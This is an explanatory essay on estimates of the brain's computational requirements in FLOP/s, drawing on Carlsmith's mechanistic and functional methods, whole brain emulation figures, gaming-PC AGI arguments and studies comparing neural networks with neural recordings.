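Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, but most of the candidates need fairly little computation. In the simplest, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. It might multiply the computation by as much as 30. Carlsmith therefore allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for transmitting the signal.

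Slower forms of learning should add very little computation. Adults grow at most a few hundred new neurons a day, and in one study adult mice replaced only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses form) over two weeks. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels as it learns. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

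Brain cells also communicate without ordinary synapses. Neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect groups of cells, but it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also seem to process some information. Improved counts show about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten scientists long believed, and each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

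Electrical synapses, which let ions flow directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. They work in a fraction of a millisecond, so a computer might have to update them at every time step. If ordinary synapses need one update a second and electrical ones need a thousand, the electrical ones have to be a thousand times rarer before we can ignore them. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor. This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because neuroscientists may focus on the signals they can measure.

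Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are personal judgements by someone trained in philosophy who consulted more than 30 experts. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s covers the models that Carlsmith finds plausible, but it is not a confidence interval, and the true requirement could well be outside it.

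### Could one neuron be as complex as a whole network?

Dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body for the neuron to add up, which is all they do in the simple models. Two signals that arrive close together on the same branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a branch can produce its own spikes. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

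Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs Anthropic, argued that processing in the dendrites should not add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes about 1,000 FLOP, and if the function that decides the output takes another 10, the total is 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these extra functions than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises only about elevenfold.

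The argument works if the computer processes every input at every time step anyway. But Carlsmith's main estimate requires much less computation because it counts synapses only when spikes arrive. If the computer still had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could make the total about 100 times larger.

A machine-learning researcher proposed a much higher figure in 2015, which Carlsmith lists as 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate treats each neuron as a small convolutional network, whose filters combine signals from different branches and different moments. Nearly all of the total comes from Purkinje cells, which are very large neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. We can reproduce the total from these figures:

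- There are about 100 million Purkinje cells.
- Each has 100,000 inputs over 5 time steps, which makes 500,000 values.
- Each has a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 values, for the branches on each dendrite, the dendrites and the time steps. This makes 50,000 values.
- Each input value meets each filter value, which takes one multiplication and one addition.
- All this happens 200 times a second, the average firing rate in Kurzweil's estimate.

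The product is 10²¹, close to the published total of 1.075 × 10²¹. The cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells have only about 15 inputs each and contribute about a ten-thousandth of the total. The researcher considered the total a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that change how neurons behave, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

The weakest step is combining every input with every value in the filter. A real synapse is on one branch, and its signal follows one path to the cell body. If we count each input value once instead of 50,000 times, the total falls to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. The cerebellum also seems unlikely to do nearly all of the brain's computing. It uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, and of the few people born without one, some have serious difficulties but others reportedly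 have only mild ones.

Better evidence for a high figure comes from an experiment by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, described in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023). They tried to replace one neuron with an artificial network. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a type of large neuron, from the fifth layer of the cortex. They recorded its response each millisecond and trained networks to predict it. Accurate prediction required a deep network of five to eight layers. A seven-layer network predicted individual spikes very well and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

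Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond to both the chemical signal and the local voltage. They make the effect of one input depend on activity at nearby synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network would need. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. With additions included, the total is about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of 10¹¹ neurons needed a network like this, the total for the brain would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

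But only about 20 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are small granule cells with few synapses. If we count only the cortex, the total is 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

The network was also much larger than it had to be. Beniaguev and his co-authors suspected this and released their data so that others could look for a smaller one. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model that matches the spikes of a detailed layer 5 pyramidal cell with a few thousand parameters, where convolutional networks had needed millions. The model uses internal memories that fade at different speeds, as the electrical and chemical traces in a real neuron do. If it has 5,000 parameters, and a computer uses each one for a multiplication and an addition every millisecond, it needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10¹⁷ for the cortex. That is slightly above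 the top of Carlsmith's range, and a still smaller model may exist.

Complex neurons may also do work that a larger number of simple ones could do instead. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds whole networks out of these model neurons in order to study the trade-off. Its networks have a total of

P = N × (kₑ + k꜀)

parameters, where N is the number of neurons, kₑ is the number of parameters for each neuron's internal workings and k꜀ is the number for its connections. With a fixed budget P, more complex neurons mean fewer of them. The complexity of a biological neuron therefore doesn't tell us how complex the units of an equally capable machine must be.

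Even if predicting a neuron did take a deep network, the neuron might not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a single pyramidal cell to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than the simple models assume. Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single cell could learn the task.

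### Emulating the brain in more detail

A computer needs many more operations per second if it has to copy the brain's physical processes. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the requirements for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Their figures depend on the simulation's level of detail. The table combines them with Carlsmith's figures for modelling each neuron separately.

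| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron, with Izhikevich's model | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron, with the Hodgkin–Huxley model | 10¹⁷ |
| A network of spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ |
| Each neuron, with a seven-layer network | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Each neuron, with a detailed physical model | 10²⁴ (very rough) |
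| The chemistry of metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ |

The individual figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the method behind Sandberg and Bostrom's other estimates would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a spiking network, ten times their figure. But most of the range in the table comes from the choice of what to simulate. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants seemed to agree that the right level was somewhere between a spiking network and metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. They were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and they were discussing how to copy a brain, which may take far more computation than matching its abilities.

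More computing power alone wouldn't be enough to emulate a brain. Today's computers could easily run detailed models of all the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, but simulating it is still hard, in large part because biologists can't measure everything the simulation would need.

### Why simulating a neuron costs more than doing its job

A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip, but that takes vastly more work. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that simulating neurons is wasteful for the same reason. If we understood the brain's algorithms, we could run them directly on a computer.

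The simulation takes a lot of computation partly because it includes details that don't affect the answer, such as the exact voltage in a wire. It also has to calculate what the real device does automatically. A transistor switches when its voltage changes, but a computer needs many operations, using many transistors of its own, to calculate that switch.

We can see how large the difference is by applying the mechanistic method to a chip whose speed we know. Carlsmith does this for the V100 graphics chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

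Some programmers ran into this problem when they simulated every transistor of the 6502, a 1970s processor that originally ran at about one million cycles per second. Their simulation ran at only about a thousand cycles per second on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster than the 6502's.

The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, shows how the computing power needed to imitate a machine depends on the accuracy we want. Byrnes cites a 2011 article about a programmer who tried to imitate the console perfectly and struggled to run its games at full speed on a PC with a clock 1,000 times faster than the console's. In the 1990s, less accurate programs had already run the same games on PCs with clocks only about eight times faster. These programs needed special fixes for some games and sometimes got pixels wrong, but the games were playable.

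We can't use these ratios to decide how much to subtract from an estimate for the brain, because the brain is not a digital chip. We can ignore the calculator's transistors only because we know the calculator is multiplying, and nobody knows what task most of the brain's circuits perform. The brain might also compute with simple physical effects that a digital computer would need many operations to reproduce. For example, an electrical circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, while a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. Carlsmith therefore warns that the mechanistic method could give a figure that is too low as well as too high.

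Still, there is some direct evidence that the brain uses more neurons than an equivalent program would need. Individual neurons are noisy, so the brain often uses many of them to represent a value that a digital computer could store once. The average of their activity is more reliable than the activity of any one neuron. Recordings also show that neurons in the same area tend to be active in coordinated patterns. According to a 2017 study by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, about ten variables are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

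If a computer only had to keep track of ten variables instead of thousands of neurons, it might need far less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. But the animals in neuroscience experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and the same neurons might show more varied patterns during harder ones. Computing even a few variables can also take many operations. For example, the position of a chess piece can be written down in a few bits, but choosing where to move it can take billions of operations.

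Carlsmith is more convinced by arguments that less than 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough than by arguments that more is necessary. One reason for a lower figure is that evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells and couldn't start again with a new design. This argument seems right for the best possible software, but not necessarily for the systems that people will build.

### Could a gaming PC be enough?

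Byrnes revises the mechanistic estimate down to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and considers this a very conservative upper bound. A better figure for the number of synapses is 10¹⁴, because the higher count of 10¹⁵ seems to come partly from assuming that all neurons have as many synapses as the pyramidal cells of the cortex. The average firing rate is probably closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike per second, because some of the fastest neurons are small and have few synapses. This gives at most about 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. Byrnes allows one FLOP for each and thinks even this may be too many, since some of what dendrites do could be simple logical operations such as AND and OR.

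These revisions alone would make 10¹⁴ a reasonable estimate, but Byrnes calls it an upper bound because a computer could run the brain's algorithms directly, which might reduce the requirement by another factor of 100. The brain also uses some of its computation for things like smell, and evolution has had almost no time to adapt it to science. The factor of 100 matters most, but Byrnes acknowledges that it has no detailed justification. Without it, 10¹⁴ is still plausible, but the true requirement could easily be higher.

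An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one of these cards could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, and still held this view in a 2024 update. The prediction is about what would be possible after people had known how to build such an AGI for three years and had time to make it efficient, not about the first AGI. Byrnes's largest doubt is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with much more computation.

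In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was that five years after AGI was first demonstrated, a system matching humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound. Byrnes speculates that the forecasters may have been imagining a scaled-up version of existing language models, without any important new ideas.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, agreed that 10¹⁴ was a good estimate of the spikes through synapses per second, but disagreed that a single graphics card would be enough. Each neuron is connected to only a small share of the neurons around it, while graphics cards reach their top speed by multiplying full grids of numbers. A card would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and waste most of its operations on them. Cannell calculated that the card would have to update about 10¹⁵ connections 100 times a second, which takes 10¹⁷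 FLOP/s. This is a good objection to copying the brain's wiring onto a graphics card, but an AGI could use a different design that suits the hardware better. Cannell also thought that the card's memory would be too slow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has made a far lower guess. He suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level general intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if humans could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995.

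One objection to the first claim is that a 286 is too slow to process video. Even low-quality video, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames per second, contains about 9 million pixels per second. A 286 typically ran at around 10 million clock cycles per second, and most instructions took several cycles, so it couldn't perform even one operation on every pixel. But blind people have general intelligence, so a machine may not need to process video. Byrnes also points out that a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory. This is probably too little to store what a person knows about the world, and the chip is too slow to make up for it by working things out again whenever it needs them.

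A home computer from 1995 could perform roughly 10⁸ operations per second, one ten-millionth of the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Nobody has proved that 10⁸ is too few, since we can't find the minimum by studying the brain. But Byrnes knows of no written argument for either of Yudkowsky's guesses, and Yudkowsky thought it might take people a hundred or even a thousand years to write a program that efficient.

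## What does a network that does one brain region's job tell us about the whole brain?

To make a mechanistic estimate, we have to decide which of the brain's physical details matter, and nobody knows for certain. We can avoid this problem if we find a computer program that already does the job of one part of the brain. We then measure how much computation the program uses and scale the figure up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. In its simplest form,

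FLOP/s for the whole brain = FLOP/s of the program ÷ the region's share of the brain

For example, if a network using 10¹² FLOP/s could do everything that 1% of the brain does, we would estimate 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

This calculation assumes that the program does the region's job, that we know the region's share of the brain, and that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation for its size. It is hard to find a region for which all three assumptions hold. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other neural circuit, but it differs from the rest of the brain in many ways. The visual cortex is more typical, but nobody can say exactly what its job is.

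### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue in the eye. It does the first processing of what we see and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million axons. Each axon comes from a retinal ganglion cell, the retina's output neuron.

Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took a computer about 100 calculations. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve reports on its own patch of the visual field, and that ten reports a second are enough because people can't tell separate images apart at higher rates. This gives

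10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec then multiplied by 100,000, roughly the ratio between the sizes of the brain and the retina, to get 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain.

But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, compensates for its own delay in tracking moving objects, and signals when an expected flash doesn't come. Moravec's figure for the retina is therefore incomplete, though it may be right for the two tasks he included.

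More recent estimates use neural networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith discusses two of these networks. The first, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues published in 2019, has three layers and predicts how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses. This is close to the limit of about 0.8, which exists because a cell doesn't respond to the same scene in exactly the same way each time.

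The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of activity. Nearly all of this goes into processing the image, so predicting more cells at once adds little computation. If one copy of the network could serve 2,500 cells, it would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for a retina of a million cells. But a typical experiment records only 5 to 15 cells. If one copy could serve only ten, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the assumed number of cells per copy can by itself change the result by a factor of 200.

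The other network, by Batty and colleagues (2017), predicts the responses of primate cells. It captures about 80% of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's varying activity that a perfect model could predict from the image. It uses about 10⁵ FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. Running a separate copy for each of a million cells would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

We also have to decide how much bigger the brain is than the retina. The answer depends on what we measure.

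| Measure of size | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's figure (calculations per second) | Whole brain, from the two networks (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |

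Even the retina's mass is uncertain. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams. Anders Sandberg argued for comparing neuron counts instead of mass, because the retina and the brain have different structures. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so a neuron count would make the brain seem too small by comparison.

The estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, and over half of those eight orders of magnitude come from disagreement about the retina itself. The networks' figures are probably too high because they are for predicting each cell's spikes, which may take far more computation than doing the retina's job, just as simulating a calculator's transistors takes more computation than multiplying two numbers.

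We can check this with an image classifier. One efficient classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten colour photographs a second. Each photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, so we might allow ten times as much computation to match the million fibres of the optic nerve. That gives 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the lower network estimate for the retina, even though the classifier both detects edges and recognises objects. It doesn't do everything the retina does, but it would be surprising if the remaining functions took 99% of the computation.

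It is also unclear whether the retina needs more or less computation for its size than the rest of the brain. It learns less than the cortex, has fewer connections and sends fewer signals back to earlier stages, which could make it easier to imitate. But Moravec suggested that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it isn't especially simple compared with other circuits and probably has a hundred types of cell.

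### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith compares the visual cortex, which receives signals from the retina, with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, the network includes the correct category about 95% of the time. A person who tried the same task scored 94.9%.

EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only classified images, scaling up by neuron count would give just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

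But the visual cortex does much more than label objects. In mice, the animal's own movements affect activity in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. V1 can also respond differently to the same image depending on where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In people, V1 fills in missing steps when an object seems to move. Vision also gives us a sense of three-dimensional space we can move through.

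EfficientNet-B2 isn't fully human-level at recognising objects either. People probably know more than 10,000 categories, including very specific ones such as a favourite mug. Classifiers also do worse on photographs unlike their training data. Their performance fell by 40% to 45% when Barbu and colleagues tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual clues from backgrounds and viewpoints.

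Carlsmith therefore compares the classifier with only a small part of the visual cortex's capacity and increases the classifier's computation to allow for human-level performance.

| Estimate | Capacity used for similar work | Share of the whole brain | Increase for human-level performance | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
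| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The factor of 10 allows for the eye's larger input. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation used by BiT-L, a bigger classifier that did much better on ObjectNet but still made many mistakes. Carlsmith admits he made up the factor of 1,000.

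The shares of capacity are also guesses, though recordings from monkeys provide a rough check. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in V1. In about half of them, the image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing, and the average for this half was about 28%. A model based on an image classifier could predict about half of that. We can multiply these figures to get

½ × 28% × ½ = 7%

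as a cautious estimate of how much of V1's activity has something in common with image classification. If we used 7% of V1 in the high estimate instead of 1%, the result would be seven times lower. But a model that predicts 7% of the variation in a region's activity doesn't necessarily do 7% of its work.

It may not make sense to ask what share of the work a classifier does. Carlsmith compares this to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow does something useful that a horse can also do, but that doesn't mean enough wheelbarrows would make a horse.

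The estimate also depends on which task we choose. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels several objects in one image, uses 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. If we started from this network and changed nothing else, the middle estimate would rise to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But finding several objects is a larger part of what the visual cortex does, so we should also increase the share of capacity we assign to it, which would bring the estimate back down.

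Carlsmith gives these results less weight than the mechanistic estimate, but treats them as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't far too low. To get well above 10¹⁷, we would have to assume that human-level classification takes about 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses, and that only 1% of V1 does this work. Both assumptions are possible but seem unlikely.

### Speech, translation and chess

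Eric Drexler used the same method in 2019 with language tasks and got lower figures. Baidu's speech recognition system, Deep Speech 2, could transcribe English and Mandarin about as accurately as people while using about 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that people use more than 0.1% of the brain's capacity to recognize speech, which gives at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system used about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation uses 1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain's total is about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

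Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in 2005 from a program by Lloyd Watts that located sounds. The program used 10¹¹ calculations per second for a task that Kurzweil assigned to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith lists all three estimates but did not check them.

These comparisons have the same problem as the image classifier comparison. Deep Speech 2 only produced a transcript, whereas a person who hears a sentence usually also understands it, notices the speaker's mood and starts to think of a reply. Drexler tried to allow for this by counting only the brain activity that could be contributing to the task, but nobody knows how to separate the activity needed for transcription from that needed for understanding.

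The functional method is clearly unsuitable for some tasks. Multiplying two long numbers in our heads keeps a large part of the brain busy for minutes, but a computer can do it in one operation. Paul Christiano has said that playing chess at a superhuman level takes less computation than an insect's brain performs. If a chess player used a tenth of the brain's capacity, the method would imply that ten insect brains could match a human one.

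The method fails for chess and long multiplication because the brain did not evolve to do them and does them very inefficiently. Vision is a better test of what brain tissue can do, and so a better basis for the estimate, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain's ability to recognise predators and food. For the same reason, the estimate may be too high for an AGI that mainly needs to do science or write software.

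### Do networks and brains represent things in similar ways?

We could be more confident that a network does a region's job if the two processed information in similar ways. Researchers usually test this by showing the same images to both. Some fit a simple model that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units, then test that model on new images.

Another approach, representational similarity analysis, doesn't require matching individual neurons to units. Researchers first measure how different the brain's responses are to each pair of images. A common measure is

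difference between images i and j = 1 − correlation(response to i, response to j)

Researchers calculate how much the brain's responses differ between the two images in each pair, which gives 4,950 differences for 100 images. They then do the same for the network and see how well the two sets of differences correlate. If the brain responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a cat and a car, a network with similar representations should do the same.

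In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues took a network trained to categorise objects and used its top layer to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. That layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, an intermediate visual area. Nobody had trained the network on brain recordings, so the resemblance came from learning a similar task.

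Bashivan and colleagues later used a network to design images that would make chosen V4 neurons fire more than they normally do. When the researchers showed these images to monkeys, the neurons did fire more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the network correctly predicted how neurons would respond to images unlike any the monkeys would normally see.

Yamins and DiCarlo suggested in 2016 that a layered network may have only a few efficient ways to learn to recognise objects, so evolution and engineers arrive at similar ones. If so, functional estimates would be more convincing, because the brain and the network would be doing roughly the same computation.

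Other results make this less certain. Cadena and colleagues found that a model based on an image classifier explained 51.6% of the explainable variance in V1, but a three-layer network trained directly on the recordings, with no training in image recognition, explained 49.8%. Networks that classify images better also tend to predict brain activity better, but Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018 that this relationship weakens among the best classifiers.

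Explaining half of the variance may also be less impressive than it sounds. Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that a trivial fact about a computer could explain half of the variation in its transistors' activity. For example, a model based only on when the computer was switched on might predict that activity well, but it wouldn't explain how the computer works.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for language in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. The match between language models and the brain's responses to speech improves as the models get larger. But a larger model may just contain more features, some of which happen to be useful for predicting brain activity, so this doesn't mean that a model must be large to do what the brain's language areas do.

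### A language model that resembles the visual cortex

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) found in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that a language model can resemble the visual cortex without processing any images. Their data came from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity.

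Other people had written five captions for each photograph. Doerig and colleagues gave these to MPNet, a language model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers averaged the five embeddings for each photograph and compared the average with the brain's responses.

The embeddings matched activity across the higher-level areas of the visual cortex. A simple model using them predicted a person's brain responses almost as well as the other participants' responses did. The researchers also predicted an embedding from a person's brain activity and searched 3.1 million captions for the closest one. Many of the captions they found were good descriptions of what the person had seen.

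Embeddings of full captions matched the brain better than embeddings of just the objects in the photograph or an average of the embeddings of the caption's separate words. This suggests that the visual cortex represents how the things in a scene relate to each other as well as what they are. But grammar contributed little to the match, since embeddings of the captions with their words scrambled had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals.

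Doerig and colleagues then trained two sets of vision networks with the same design on the same 48,000 photographs. One set learned to produce the embedding of each photograph's caption, and the other learned to list the objects in the photograph. The caption-trained networks matched the higher visual areas better. They also beat 13 other vision models in all but one of the comparisons across three parts of the visual cortex, even though those models were trained on one million to hundreds of millions of images.

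The comparison of training data is less striking than it seems, because MPNet had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Its developers had also tuned it to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same photograph, using captions from the collection that supplied the experiment's photographs. The participants had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, and may have affected the result by silently describing the photographs to help themselves remember.

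These results are a problem for the functional estimate from image classifiers. If the visual cortex represents whole scenes, labelling objects is an even smaller part of its job than it seemed. But the better-matching networks had the same design as the ones that only listed objects, so they needed about the same amount of computation to run. So representing more of the scene doesn't have to take much more computation.

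The results also show that a system can resemble a brain region without doing its job. MPNet can't see. It only processed captions, and the people who wrote them did all the visual processing. Dividing MPNet's computation by the visual cortex's share of the brain therefore wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of the whole brain's computation, however closely MPNet matched the visual cortex.

Later studies suggest that the match depends on many details. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compares six kinds of captions and five language models, and finds that both affect how well the embeddings predict brain activity. Machine-written captions often did better than human ones. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) reports that the layers of vision models roughly follow the order of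 the brain's visual areas, but do not correspond to them one to one. In one region, much of the match came from images with animate content, such as people or animals, so a good overall score can depend on a few broad distinctions.

### Networks that do the job differently

A network can also do a task well without resembling the brain. The best evidence comes from grid cells, neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at locations that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, whose place cells typically fire in only one or a few locations.

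In 2018, two research groups trained networks to do path integration, or keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Some of the networks' units developed grid-like firing patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, later explained mathematically why these patterns should be triangular in networks whose units, like real neurons, can't have negative firing rates. Their trained networks also fitted brain recordings better than hand-designed models. Grid cells seemed to be a natural solution to path integration, and it seemed that researchers could learn what a brain region does by finding a task that makes networks develop similar cells.

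Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Each network had to work out its position in a simulated room 2.2 metres square from information about its movements. The researchers counted a network as successful if its average error was under 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one of its units had a sufficiently grid-like pattern.

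Most of the networks learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells, even though the researchers had concentrated on settings that had produced them before. The format in which a network had to output its position mattered most. Networks that output coordinates didn't develop grid cells, and neither did networks whose output units each responded most strongly near one location. Grid cells appeared when each output unit also had a ring of inhibition around its preferred location, which real place cells don't have.

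Even then, the exact shape of this ring mattered. In one set of 1,086 training runs with settings that should have produced grid cells according to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, only one run did better than the reference networks, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starting values did not. The brain also has several groups of grid cells, each with a pattern about 1.4 times as widely spaced as the last. Almost all the networks had only one spacing, which depended on a setting the programmers chose.

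Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, disputed the claim that the effect was fragile and argued that the critics needed to consider their results in light of the published theory. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that grid cells almost never appear unless researchers build them in by other means. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, takes a position between the two. It finds that networks can develop triangular patterns just by learning to represent position efficiently, but that path integration makes the patterns line up with each other, as they do in the brain.

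This dispute matters a lot to neuroscientists who want to use networks to learn what a brain region is for. It matters less for the functional estimate, which only requires the network to perform as well as the region does. Thousands of networks tracked their position accurately without grid cells, and we could use any of them to estimate how much computation path integration takes. But the region containing grid cells is also important for memory, so we still wouldn't know what share of the region's work the networks had done.

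### Does the rest of the brain work the same way?

We could generalize from even a perfect imitation of the visual cortex to the whole brain only if other regions need similar amounts of computation. This is more likely if the brain uses the same basic machinery for many tasks. Cannell (2015) argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that it does. In this view, people are born with a general learning system, a system of rewards, a rough layout for the brain and a few simple circuits, and they learn nearly everything else.

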